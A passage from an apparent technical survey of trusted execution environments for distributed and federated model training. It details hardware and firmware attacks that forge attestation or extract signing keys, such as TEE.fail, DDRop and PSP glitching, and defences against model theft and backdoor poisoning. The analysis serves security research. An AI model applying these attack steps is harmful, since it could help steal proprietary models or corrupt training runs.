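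A very large number of phones have TrustZone, but it was not designed for remote attestation. *SoK: Understanding Designs Choices and Pitfalls of Trusted Execution Environments* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) leaves it out of its survey partly because it has no built-in measurement that a remote user could verify. Phone makers have to add one themselves.

Apple's platform security guide describes a replay-protection tree for the Secure Enclave that is much like the one in client SGX. The root of Apple's tree is in the Secure Enclave's own on-chip memory. Both designs protect a small amount of memory, which keeps the tree short. But the Secure Enclave runs only Apple's software, so an app developer can't run a training program in it.

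Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP is designed on the assumption that the company housing the machine will not attack the hardware, but does not rely on that company to run the hypervisor honestly. This distinction does not hold for a volunteer, who alone houses the machine and runs the hypervisor.

### Memory encryption on volunteers' computers

Most volunteers' desktop computers have no TEE that could protect a training program. TDX and SEV-SNP are features of server processors, and Intel dropped SGX from its client chips with the 11th and 12th generations, as *SecScale* (2024) notes. Some of these computers have a simpler feature that encrypts all of memory with one key, and the processor generates a new key at each boot. This feature, which AMD calls Transparent Secure Memory Encryption (TSME), protects against someone who removes the memory modules or restarts the machine to read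 what is left in them.

In 2026, AMD removed TSME from consumer Ryzen 9000 processors through a firmware update, without announcing it. The Next Web's *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM* describes how a Linux user, Ben Kilpatrick, noticed in April that a security audit of a Ryzen 7 9700X listed memory encryption as "Not supported". He persuaded the motherboard maker MSI to investigate. MSI tested a consumer chip and a business-class PRO chip in the same board with the same firmware, and TSME worked only on the PRO chip. The setting was still in the consumer machine's menu, but switching it on had no effect.

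AMD at first said that memory encryption was only for PRO processors. After complaints, it promised to restore the option in July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs*. Asus released test firmware that re-enabled it on some boards before then.

The episode mattered most to people worried about theft, including participants in federated learning who keep private data on their computers. It made little difference to developers worried about the volunteer. TSME doesn't isolate a program from the host, so anyone who controls the operating system can read the decrypted data through the processor. It also produces no attestation quote, so the developer has no reliable way to find out if a volunteer switches it off in the firmware menu.

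## Physical attacks on enclaves and attestation keys

A volunteer who contributes a server with TDX or SEV-SNP can open its case and reach the memory slots. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four attacks that use this access to defeat Intel's or AMD's server TEEs, with equipment costing between about $50 and $1,000. Some of the attacks observe memory traffic to recover a signing key, while others change what the processor reads back from memory.

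### Recovering a signing key from encrypted traffic

Eavesdropping on an enclave's memory has become much cheaper. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, recorded the memory addresses an enclave accessed, which the processor doesn't encrypt, and used them to work out the program's access patterns. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, cite a cost of around $170,000 for such a setup, but they built their own for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand equipment.

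In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap and then TEE.fail, which extends it. WireTap worked on SGX servers with DDR4 memory and cost about $1,000, according to *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing*, an article by Keysight, which tests hardware security. TEE.fail works on DDR5, the memory in current servers, so it can attack TDX and the latest version of SEV-SNP.

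AES-XTS turns equal data at the same address into equal ciphertext. Both attacks exploit this, which puts signing keys at particular risk. To sign a quote, a program picks a new secret number $k$ and multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, the program splits $k$ into short pieces and looks each one up in a table of precomputed results. Cryptographers write this code so that its timing and memory accesses don't depend on the secret, but the program still writes each result to memory, where it becomes one of a few recognisable ciphertexts.

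Suppose each piece is two bits long, so that the table has four entries. With invented ciphertexts, an attacker might have this dictionary for the address where the program puts the result:

| Piece of $k$ | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext | 41c9 | e06b | 7d12 | a8f3 |

If the ciphertexts a8f3, 41c9 and 7d12 then appear on the bus, the secret number starts with 11 00 10.

The number $k$ is only good for one signature, but it gives away the private key $d$. A signature consists of two numbers, $r$ and $s$, and the program calculates $s$ from the hash $z$ of the signed data:

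$$s = k^{-1}(z + r d) \bmod n$$

Everything here except $k$ and $d$ is public, including the constant $n$. Someone who knows $k$ can solve for the key:

$$d = r^{-1}(s k - z) \bmod n$$

One signature is therefore enough, and Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel key by watching a single signing operation.

WireTap recovered the attestation key, which signs quotes. TEE.fail recovered the key one step up the signing chain, the PCK, which certifies attestation keys. With the PCK, an attacker can generate attestation keys at will and certify them without involving Intel's quoting enclave. TEE.fail attacked a machine with the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel's attestation gives.

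AMD's ciphertext hiding did not stop the attack either. On a Zen 5 server with the feature, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from the widely used cryptographic library OpenSSL while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine.

They also attacked an application's keys. Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private contracts in SGX, gives every node the same master key. The researchers extracted one node's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without needing Intel's keys. A training network that encrypts its model under one key for all its nodes would have the same weakness.

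### One key, any number of false nodes

A quote is a signed string of data, and the signature is the only part that an attacker can't write without the key. Someone with the key can sign a quote containing the approved measurements, the verifier's latest nonce and the public key of whatever computer is applying to join, and can do this for one computer after another. Using a new nonce each time or tying the quote to a connection doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can include the correct values before signing. Chuang and colleagues note that the forged quotes work on any processor, so a false node can be an old laptop without a TEE.

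Each Intel server has its own keys, so a leak from one does not expose the others. But a verifier can't tell from a quote whether the key behind it has leaked. Keysight calls this "break once, run everywhere", because extracting one key casts doubt on every quote from that type of machine. Intel could revoke a leaked key if it knew about the leak, but it would have no reason to investigate if the attacker kept the leak secret.

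The false nodes' quotes all lead back to the same PCK certificate, because the attacker has only one PCK. A verifier could limit how many nodes it admits per certificate, so that the attacker would have to extract a key from another server for each further batch of false nodes. The limit could be one for large GPU servers that normally run one training node each, but it would have to be higher for servers that legitimately host several confidential virtual machines.

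TEE.fail also undermined GPU attestation without compromising a GPU. The researchers used dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running applications in TDX. They presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran a notebook server and a chatbot interface without TEE protection while passing Nvidia's confidential-computing checks.

The attack works because only measured software in the virtual machine ties an Nvidia report to that machine. An attacker who can forge the virtual machine's quote doesn't have to run that software. A volunteer could therefore use ordinary graphics cards to join a training network, as long as a confidential GPU somewhere else answers the verifier's challenge.

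### Two addresses for one piece of memory

Attackers can also interfere with memory by creating an alias, so that they can reach an enclave's data through a second, unguarded address.

BadRAM, published in December 2024, created aliases by falsifying the data stored in a small chip on the memory module. heise online's *BadRAM* explains that modules have carried such chips since the late 1990s as a kind of digital data sheet. The false data makes the processor treat the module as larger than it is, and the extra addresses point to memory already in use. Processor makers responded with the boot-time alias check.

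Battering RAM, which researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham disclosed in 2025, gets past that check because its interposer passes signals through unchanged during start-up. The interposer costs less than $50. The attacker later flips a switch, and the interposer redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to the security news site The Hacker News.

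The attacker's access depends on how the processor manages its encryption keys. Since all SGX enclaves on a server share one key, an attacker can record a victim enclave's ciphertext and replay it into their own enclave, and the processor will decrypt it. The researchers could read and write SGX enclave memory this way. SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine a separate key, so they attacked its attestation instead. According to Keysight, they captured the encrypted launch measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and replayed it while a backdoored one was starting. AMD's security processor then attested the backdoored machine as legitimate.

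The Battering RAM interposer fits only DDR4, so the researchers could not test TDX, which runs on DDR5 servers. DDR5 also formats commands differently, which makes the interposer's way of redirecting addresses impractical. For about a year, the only interposer attacks on DDR5 were passive.

### Writes that never arrive

DDRop, which De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, uses an interposer to make the memory module discard a chosen write rather than redirect it. The interposer also prevents the processor from detecting the loss. The old value stays in place and decrypts without an error because the encryption has no freshness check.

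The interposer's parts cost $159, not counting labour or development. It runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers slowed the bus and were easier to notice. The attacker needs one short visit to install it and does the rest in software. The researchers list data-centre technicians, tampering during delivery and legal orders as ways to get physical access, but a volunteer who hosts a learning node already has it.

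On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues turned missing writes into control over memory:

1. Intel's TDX module keeps an encrypted page table for each virtual machine, which determines what physical memory the machine can reach.
2. When the module sets up a new page of this table, it first fills the page with empty entries.
3. The interposer drops those writes, so the page keeps old ciphertext that the attacker prepared earlier.
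4. The ciphertext decrypts into entries of the attacker's choice, and the attacker's own virtual machine can now reach any physical address.

This works every time. What the attacker can do next depends on which of Intel's two integrity modes the server uses:

| Result on TDX | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupting another virtual machine's memory or records | Works | Blocked |
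| Switching another virtual machine to debug mode and reading it | Works | Blocked |
| Forging the launch measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine | Works | Works |

In logical integrity mode, the processor's ownership bit shows that some TDX virtual machine wrote a line of memory, but not which machine. The attacker's virtual machine can therefore overwrite another's records. The two machines have different encryption keys, so whatever the attacker writes becomes random noise to the victim. This is enough to switch on debug mode, because that takes a single bit. A random bit is right half the time, so the attacker needs two attempts on average. The host can then copy out the victim's memory in plaintext through the normal debugging interface. Afterwards, the attacker restores the original ciphertext, and the victim continues with its attestation status unchanged.

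Cryptographic integrity mode stops this because the MAC on each line depends on the key, and the victim's key doesn't match what the attacker wrote. But the attacker's own virtual machine has the right key for its own records, so it can use the altered page table to replace its launch measurement with that of an approved program. The TDX module then issues a valid report with the false measurement.

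An attacker who can forge the launch measurement can also defeat the rest of measured boot, because a rogue virtual machine with malicious firmware can extend the runtime registers with the approved hashes while running different code.

A tampered server can request attestation quotes for any public key. An attacker could therefore use one such server to attest false nodes elsewhere without extracting a key, for as long as the server keeps running.

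Cryptographic integrity therefore protects a cloud customer much better than a developer who relies on volunteers. It protects a virtual machine already running on somebody else's tampered server, but a volunteer can start a rogue one instead of attacking it, and ask the developer for the model key.

### Glitching the security processor

An attacker who takes over AMD's security processor, called the Platform Security Processor (PSP), has no need to tap memory.

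In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren, Jacob and colleagues (2021) attacked the first three generations of AMD's Zen server processors by briefly disturbing the supply voltage while the Platform Security Processor (PSP) was starting. This caused an error in the PSP's start-up code that let them run their own code on it. They gained access to the memory of protected virtual machines and to the secrets from which AMD's signing keys are derived.

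AMD's signing key depends on the firmware version, but the researchers could use the underlying secrets to calculate valid keys for any version. They could also forge reports without further access to the machine, so a single successful glitch has much the same consequences as TEE.fail. AMD can't change the start-up code on chips it has already sold, because the code is in read-only memory.

### Breaking SEV-SNP without opening the case

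Someone who holds a node also controls the host, so they can use software-only attacks too, which are usually easier. Several such attacks published in 2026 exploit the PSP's own operations.

When an AMD server starts, the PSP sets up the Reverse Map Table, which prevents the hypervisor from tampering with protected memory. The PSP's writes to the table travel over the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of the chip. But the motherboard maker's firmware configures some of the routes on that network, and SEV-SNP does not trust or verify this firmware.

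Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, found that the firmware could change the routes for traffic to devices such as network cards. The Infinity Fabric checks these routes first even for memory traffic, although AMD's documentation implied that memory traffic had separate routes. Malicious firmware can therefore divert the PSP's writes, so that the table never gets its proper contents and the PSP continues as if it had. The researchers forged attestation reports and ran a victim's virtual machine in debug mode. Tom's Hardware puts the success rate at 100%. The effect is similar to DDRop's, but the writes are lost inside the processor package and the attack doesn't require physical access.

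*Mior* (2026) diverts the PSP's reads as well as its writes to a device the attacker controls. The PSP's start-up checks then succeed even though the real memory protections are not in place. This lets the hypervisor read and change virtual machines' memory or forge valid attestation reports. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) instead changes a setting so that the PSP ignores newer data in the main processor's caches. The PSP then works from outdated memory, which again lets the hypervisor turn on debug mode. Schlüter and Shinde confirmed the attack on Zen 4 and Zen 5 servers.

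*SKYFALL*, disclosed in November 2026, lets privileged software sample data that a confidential virtual machine has left in the processor's cache.

Staleus doesn't apply to TDX, which has no equivalent of the PSP, but Intel's interconnect may still be vulnerable. Schlüter and colleagues looked at Intel first and gave up because its checks are proprietary and undocumented.

### What an update can fix

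The software attacks on the PSP exploit settings that AMD could lock or check, and AMD treats them as its responsibility. It accepted *Staleus* as within SEV-SNP's scope and issued an advisory, and it acknowledged Fabricked as a vulnerability. Once AMD releases a fix, the version-dependent signing key lets a verifier refuse machines without the fix, unless someone has glitched the PSP.

More faults of this kind are likely, because the Infinity Fabric's settings are spread over dozens of components and *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* argues that nobody can test every combination. A developer who depends on SEV-SNP should expect to raise the minimum firmware version regularly and to lose some volunteers each time.

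The bus attacks are much harder to fix than BadRAM was. Cryptographic integrity mode helps against Battering RAM's aliases, but the third-generation Xeons used to demonstrate that attack don't offer it.

For WireTap and TEE.fail, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine. Programmers can rewrite signing code so that its ciphertexts don't repeat, and Intel could do this in its own enclaves. Chuang and colleagues used the Secret Network attack to show that this isn't enough, because an interposer could still extract the application's keys even if Intel's were safe.

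DDRop exploits the lack of freshness checks in memory encryption. Firmware could at most close particular routes, such as the page-table trick. Servers need new memory encryption hardware to rule out the whole family of attacks, and the machines that volunteers own today will remain in use for years.

### Whose job is physical security?

Intel and AMD say that their products don't promise protection against bus attacks. AMD plans no mitigations for Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) or TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel decided not to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a vulnerability, for WireTap or Battering RAM because it had already stated the limits of AES-XTS against physical attackers in 2021. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the DDR5 attack doesn't change this position.

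(Intel had other warning of what was coming. The security company Fortanix had already told it privately about a potential attack using an interposer that can replay data.)

Chuang and colleagues reply that manufacturers rely on the operator for physical security, but many applications use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator. Blockchain networks often let anyone with a valid quote join from anywhere. One of their targets was BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions worth millions of dollars a month. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of users without detection.

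Intel and AMD correctly say that they never promised protection against an interposer, and customers could have learned this from the technical documents. But the protection they do promise depends on who has the machine, and an ordinary attestation quote doesn't show that. Intel tells relying parties to understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected, and suggests that owners use certificates to identify their machines. After TEE.fail, some deployments began checking where a machine is or admitting only listed processors. A network of anonymous volunteers can't do either without becoming less open.

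### Consequences for a training network

The table assumes that the attacker holds a node and that the developer sends the model key to any machine with a valid quote. A "rogue machine" is a virtual machine that runs the attacker's code but passes attestation as the approved one.

| Attack | Stolen parameters | False nodes | Corrupted computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, TEE.fail | A forged quote obtains the model key | Any number, on any computer | False nodes run any code |
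| Battering RAM on SGX | Read from the enclave | Any number, if the attacker also reads the attestation key | Enclave data overwritten |
| Battering RAM on SEV-SNP | A rogue machine obtains the model key | Any number while the tampered server runs | The rogue machine runs altered code |
| DDRop on TDX, logical integrity | Read from the approved virtual machine | Any number while the tampered server runs | Data overwritten or left out of date |
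| DDRop on TDX, cryptographic integrity | A rogue machine obtains the model key | Any number while the tampered server runs | The rogue machine runs altered code |
| Glitched PSP on SEV-SNP | Read from the approved virtual machine | Any number, on any computer | False nodes run any code |
| Fabricked, Mior on SEV-SNP | Read by the hypervisor | Any number while the unpatched server runs | Data overwritten by the hypervisor |

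Stealing a signing key is nearly as useful to an attacker as stealing the model. TEE.fail can't decrypt millions of parameters by matching ciphertexts, but an attacker can use a stolen key to forge a node that stores everything unencrypted, and the developer's key service will send that node the model key.

Splitting the model into stages offers less protection than it seemed to when each stage had a different holder. Suppose a network divides its model into seven stages and assigns each new node to one at random. An attacker who adds false nodes one after another will collect all seven stages after about 18 nodes on average:

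$$7\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{7}\right) \approx 18.2$$

False nodes also remove the main benefit of attested training, which was that a node running the approved program could not multiply its update to replace the model. The aggregator must again rely on clipping and robust averaging, which both work badly when one person controls most of the nodes. With a clipping limit of 1, one attacker among 100 honest nodes can move the model by about 0.01 per round. If the attacker adds 900 false nodes, they can move it by about 0.9. A median fails with fewer false nodes, because 101 of them outnumber the 100 honest nodes and can control the median of every parameter.

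The TEE.fail demonstrations involved blockchains, a notebook server and a chatbot, so it is uncertain how well an attacker could manage hundreds of false nodes in a real training run. The nodes would have to send plausible updates on time, which takes some computing power. But a volunteer who only wants to be paid could train one node honestly, submit slightly noisy copies of its update from the others, and collect fees for a hundred nodes.

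## Enclaves and attestation on federated clients

A phone or field camera has much less protected memory for training than a server with TDX or SEV-SNP. Most such devices rely on Arm's TrustZone, which separates a small secure area from the ordinary operating system. On the HiKey 960, a development board with phone-class hardware, the secure area has 16 megabytes of the board's 4 gigabytes of memory. TrustZone doesn't impose this limit, but device makers keep the area small because a larger one exposes more to attack.

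Sixteen megabytes can hold about 4 million 32-bit parameters, and training also needs space for gradients and activations. One layer of a small language model like Llama 3.2 1B has about 60 million parameters. Researchers have therefore tried training the model in pieces, protecting only some of its layers, or running the training outside the secure hardware and using that hardware to keep a record of it.

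### Training one layer at a time

Mo, Haddadi and colleagues (2021), in *PPFL*, put the training inside TrustZone one layer at a time. They wanted to stop phone users and the server's operator from using the updates to learn about other people's data. For each layer, PPFL works as follows:

1. The server picks clients with enough secure memory for the layer and sends them its current parameters, encrypted.
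2. On each client, the ordinary operating system runs the local data through the layers that are already finished. It passes the resulting activations to TrustZone.
3. Inside TrustZone, the client decrypts the new layer, attaches a small classifier to it, computes the error and adjusts both.
4. The client encrypts the adjusted layer and sends it to the server, which averages the clients' versions inside its own enclave.
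5. After enough rounds, the server releases the finished layer unencrypted to all clients and starts on the next one.

Finished layers never change again, so TrustZone doesn't have to send gradients back to them.

Because of the last step, PPFL hides the updates but not most of the model. Every client eventually holds the finished layers in plaintext, except perhaps the final one. Mo and colleagues suggest keeping that layer in TrustZone because it is the most useful for membership inference, an attack that determines whether a particular record was in the training data. This does little for a developer who wants to keep a proprietary model from device holders.

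PPFL protected the training data well in tests on two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The precision of membership inference fell from 87% for one classifier and 77% for the other to about 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. An attack that reconstructs training images from gradients produced only noise.

PPFL assumes an attacker who has full control of the operating system but follows the training protocol and does not use side channels or physical attacks. This reasonably describes a curious phone owner, but not someone who wants to poison the model. The prototype used hard-coded encryption keys, so it did not test how a server would attest a phone before sending it anything.

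### What the extra passes cost

PPFL's times for one round of ordinary training and one round for every layer were:

| Model | Ordinary training | PPFL, all layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 45 minutes | 108 minutes | 2.4 |
| AlexNet | 63 minutes | 239 minutes | 3.8 |
| VGG9 | 48 minutes | 365 minutes | 7.6 |

These are small networks, but Mo and colleagues processed one example at a time, which makes the times an upper bound. Most of the increase comes from repeated work. Let $F_k$ and $B_k$ be the costs of the forward and backward passes through layer $k$, and $C$ the cost of running and training a classifier. For a model with $L$ layers, ordinary training costs

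$$\sum_{k=1}^{L}(F_k+B_k)+C$$

per example, while training each layer separately costs

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{l}F_k+B_l+C\right)$$

The client must rerun the first layer while training every later one, and it must run a classifier each time. Suppose a forward pass through a layer takes 1 unit of compute, a backward pass takes 2 and the classifier takes 3. The total rises from 12 to 21 units with three layers and from 33 to 105 with ten, so the method gets relatively slower as models get deeper.

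Mo and colleagues also report overheads of at most 15% in processor time, 18% in memory and 21% in energy. These figures compare PPFL with layer-by-layer training outside TrustZone, so they exclude the overhead of the repeated passes.

However, a phone doesn't have to take part in every stage. Training one layer of AlexNet took 39 to 77 minutes, about as long as an ordinary round for the whole model. Sometimes the first few layers alone are also accurate enough. PPFL needed 97 rounds to match the accuracy that AlexNet reached in 150 rounds of ordinary training, but for VGG9 it needed 171 rounds and nearly three times the network traffic.

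Training layers in pairs, where both fit into secure memory, reduced AlexNet's 97 rounds to about 27. *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (2022) describes GradSec, which drops layer-by-layer training and protects the gradients of only some layers. This made it much faster than PPFL, according to *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy via Stateful Proofs* (2024). *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (2025) studies clients that run in confidential virtual machines, which have room for a whole model but need a server processor.

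### Hiding only some of the layers

Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020) had already tried a less demanding arrangement on the same board in *DarkneTZ*. The operating system runs the first layers of a trained model in ordinary memory and passes the activations to TrustZone. TrustZone decrypts the last layers, runs them and returns only the prediction. The device can also fine-tune the model this way.

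They chose the last layers because the first ones mostly learn general features, such as the colours in a scene, while the last ones retain more about particular training examples. Hiding only the output layer reduced membership inference to random guessing and added 3% overhead. Filling the secure memory with layers added up to 10%. They assume an attacker who controls the operating system but can't get into TrustZone.

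Pelta hides part of a model for a different purpose, to make it harder for a malicious client to design adversarial examples that fool the model. An attacker usually designs these by following the gradients from the model's output back to its input to find which small input changes have the most effect. Pelta keeps some critical parameters, and the backward pass through them, inside the client's TEE, so the malicious client sees only part of the model.

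As *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy via Stateful Proofs* points out, Pelta, PPFL and GradSec do not use the TEE to prevent poisoning. DarkneTZ doesn't either. Someone who controls the operating system can mislabel the data or send invented activations to the protected layers, which will process them correctly.

### Rebuilding a model from its exposed layers

Partial shielding also depends on the exposed layers revealing little about the hidden ones. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested this by implementing five representative schemes. Their attacker controls everything outside the TEE and has access to public models, but does not use side channels. The attack has three steps:

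1. Work out the model's architecture and download a public model with the same or an equivalent one.
2. Overwrite its parameters with those that the device exposes.
3. Train the result on a small set of inputs labelled by the device itself, equal to less than 1% of the original training data.

The table shows the results for ResNet18, an image classifier, on a data set with 100 classes:

| What the TEE hides | Accuracy of the stolen copy | Accuracy of membership inference |
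|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% | 82.8% |
| The last layer (DarkneTZ) | 70.1% | 81.1% |
| The first four layers (Serdab) | 78.0% | 82.9% |
| The largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 74.8% | 67.6% |
| A random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 79.3% | 76.3% |
| Non-linear layers, with the others scrambled (ShadowNet) | 78.5% | 83.7% |
| Everything | 15.4% | 50.0% |

Hiding a random fifth of the layers reduced the accuracy of the attacker's stolen model by only about two percentage points. ShadowNet's scrambling was no better, because the attacker could recover 95% of the scrambled weights by comparing them with the public model.

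In DarkneTZ's own tests, membership inference failed when one layer was hidden, but in tests by Zhang, Gong and colleagues the attack was right 81% of the time. They explain that the earlier tests used a weaker attacker, who did not start from a public model. Hiding more of the last layers would restore the protection. For ResNet18, membership inference did no better than guessing once the TEE ran 24% of the computation. Preventing model theft was much harder. On three of the four data sets, the TEE had to run the entire model before the stolen copy was no better than one made without any exposed layers.

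Those tests used finished models, but a federated client is probably harder to protect. PPFL rejected partial shielding partly because clients see a new version of the model every round, which gives an attacker many snapshots to compare.

### Separating public and private parameters before training

Zhang, Gong and colleagues argue that these schemes fail because developers train the model before splitting it. Training on private data changes parameters throughout the network, so the exposed part contains private information wherever developers make the split.

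Their own system, TEESlice, divides the model before training. It freezes a public model and adds small trainable layers, called slices, alongside the existing ones. Each slice is about one-eighteenth the size of the layer it accompanies. During training, TEESlice repeatedly removes the slices with the least influence, as long as accuracy stays within about 1% of the original model's. After training, the device keeps all the remaining slices in the TEE and runs most of the public model on an ordinary GPU.

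The GPU's inputs could still reveal what the slices computed, so the TEE masks them. It adds a random number $r$ to each activation $h$ and asks the GPU to apply the public layer $g$ to the sum. For a linear layer without a constant term,

$$g(h+r)-g(r)=g(h)$$

so the TEE can subtract $g(r)$, which it or the developer calculated in advance. If the layer multiplies by 3, the activation is 5 and the mask is 9, the GPU receives 14 and returns 42. The TEE subtracts 27 and gets 15. (The real system uses modular arithmetic, so that the masked number gives nothing away, and a new mask each time.)

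The TEE can also check the GPU's work without repeating it. Suppose the layer multiplies by a matrix $W$. The TEE picks a random vector $s$ and calculates $Ws$ in advance. When the GPU returns a result $y$ for the input $h$, the TEE tests whether

$$y^{\mathsf T}s=h^{\mathsf T}(Ws)$$

This requires two short multiplications instead of a full matrix product, and a wrong result is very unlikely to pass.

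In the ResNet18 test in the table, a thief's copy of a TEESlice model reached only 10.9% accuracy, and membership inference did no better than guessing. The TEE ran about 5% of the computation on average across models and data sets. On a desktop with SGX and a GPU, TEESlice was 6 to 47 times as fast as running the whole model in SGX, but 1.4 to 12 times slower than running it without protection.

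This is the most convincing way to keep parameters from a client's holder, if a suitable public model exists. Mo and colleagues had tried a similar idea in a PPFL experiment, where clients received frozen public layers and trained only the final ones inside TrustZone. Processor time rose by less than 7%, but VGG16's final layers did not fit until the team cut them to a quarter of their width. TEESlice's slices are much smaller, but the experiments used them only to run trained models. Training slices on a phone would take more secure memory because the backward pass needs stored activations.

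### Recording how the training ran

Developers who don't mind clients seeing the model can use the secure area to verify that clients trained it honestly. Zhang and colleagues at Virginia Tech do this with Sentinel (a different system from the SENTINEL for pipeline training). The training program runs in ordinary memory, and TrustZone holds a recorder and a signing key.

The developer first adds instructions to the training code that send data to the recorder as the program runs. The recorder keeps the control flow and the critical variables as evidence. The control flow is the sequence of jumps, function calls and returns, which shows whether the program took the expected path. The critical variables include settings such as the learning rate, which must not change during training, and the weights, gradients and loss, which may change only in certain ways. For example, only the optimiser,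 the part of the program that applies gradients, may alter the weights.

After each round, TrustZone signs a hash of this evidence together with the update and a challenge from the server:

$$\sigma=\operatorname{Sign}\big(H(\text{control flow},\ \text{variables},\ \text{update},\ \text{challenge})\big)$$

The server compares the evidence with what the approved program should have done, and discards the update if anything differs. Many attestation systems compress the control-flow record into a single hash, but Sentinel sends it in full. Training repeats the same few operations, so the record stays manageable and the server can check it quickly.

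Zhang and colleagues measured the overhead on Raspberry Pi 5 computers, using image and text classifiers. Training took 9% to 20% longer and used less than 1% more memory. The evidence for one pass over the data took up 2 to 119 kilobytes, and the server checked it in 2 to 6 milliseconds.

They then tested two ways of planting a backdoor in a system of 100 clients. One redirected the program to a malicious optimiser, and the other replaced the finished update. On CIFAR-10 with unevenly distributed data, the second attack gave these results:

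| Defence | Backdoor success | Accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 67.8% | 63.2% |
| Median | 93.0% | 63.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 69.0% | 62.8% |
| Krum | 99.9% | 45.5% |
| FLTrust | 26.5% | 63.2% |
| Sentinel | 0.0% | 63.0% |

Krum did especially badly because the attack came from earlier work on defeating it. Sentinel also reduced the backdoor's success to 0% in the other seven targeted tests. But both attacks were of the kinds that Sentinel's recorder monitors, so the tests provide little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who attacks the recorder's source of information.

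That matters because Sentinel's attacker is someone who hacks into another person's device. Zhang and colleagues trust TrustZone, the instructions added to the training program, and the privileged code that protects those instructions. A phone's holder may control all of these except TrustZone, and could send the recorder the events of an honest training run along with a malicious update. TrustZone would sign both. In this respect, Sentinel assumes a weaker attacker than PPFL, which lets the attacker take over the operating system.

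Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work that takes another approach, in which the TEE repeats part of the training and compares the results. This doesn't depend on honest reports from outside. If the TEE repeated a random 5% of the steps, a holder who falsified 50 of them would escape detection with probability $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. A holder who only multiplied the final update by 100 would falsify just one step, so the TEE would always need to check that one. The repeated steps must also fit into secure memory, so the size limit applies here too.

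Checks like these can also catch free-riders, who skip some or all of the work but still benefit from the shared model. *Emerging Paradigms for Securing Federated Learning Systems* (2025) describes using trusted counters to detect them.

### Attestation without secrets in memory

When a client trains in an ordinary enclave and sends its update over an attested connection, the aggregator trusts anything it receives over that connection, so anyone who extracts the connection's key can send whatever they like. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of VerifiableFL under a new name, is an attempt to remove this dependence on secrets.

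An exclave is a proposed new kind of protected environment that prevents outsiders from changing its code or data but isn't designed to stop them from reading either. The only secret is the signing key, which stays in a separate security processor. Each time an exclave finishes a task, the security processor signs a record containing hashes of the code, the inputs and the output.

An auditor can then connect the records by matching outputs to inputs. Suppose a client has to train, add random noise to its update for privacy, and send the result to the aggregator. With invented hashes, an honest round looks like this:

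| Task | Input hashes | Output hash |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Model 71c0, data 2e9b | 8d44 |
| Adding noise | 8d44 | f013 |
| Aggregation | f013 and the other clients' updates | 5ba8 |

If the holder multiplies the update by 100 after the noise step, the aggregator's record will contain a different hash, such as a6e2. No approved task has a6e2 as its output, so the chain breaks. If the holder skips the noise step, the aggregator receives 8d44. Every hash then has a legitimate origin, but the auditor can see that a step is missing. Altering the training code changes the code hash, and swapping the data between rounds changes 2e9b.

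The auditor sees only a hash of the data, so the audit doesn't reveal anyone's photographs or medical records. For the same reason, data poisoned before the first round passes the audit unless the developer requires a separate screening task. In one experiment, an exclave that removed abusive text from each client's data took 257 seconds, adding about 2% to the training time. Detecting false labels or staged scenes would require other checks.

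Guo and colleagues tested ExclaveFL on cloud servers with AMD SEV-SNP, using up to four clients. They trained GPT-2 and a smaller version of it on Wikipedia text with Nvidia H100 GPUs, and two other language models and two image classifiers on ordinary processors. Throughput fell by 5% to 11% compared with unprotected training. Signing a record took about 4 milliseconds, but hashing a gigabyte of data took 687 milliseconds. For 100 clients over 1,000 rounds, an auditor could verify all the signatures and connect the records in 19 seconds. The experiments measured overhead but not a detection rate, so the case for detection rests on the design.

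Guo and colleagues assume the strongest attacker considered in any of these systems. All participants may collude, control their hosts and read everything in the protected memory. They exclude only advanced physical attacks, such as extracting the key from the security processor. The system also does not try to hide the model, because it is intended for groups of participants, such as hospitals, that will all receive the model anyway.

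Real exclaves would need a change to AMD's firmware, which only AMD can make. The prototype instead uses a TPM emulated in software, whose signing key is in the main processor's protected memory. So the version Guo and colleagues measured still depends on the kind of secret exclaves are meant to eliminate.

### A holder with a probe or a pulse generator

None of these systems claims to withstand a holder who attacks the hardware, but they would fail in different ways.

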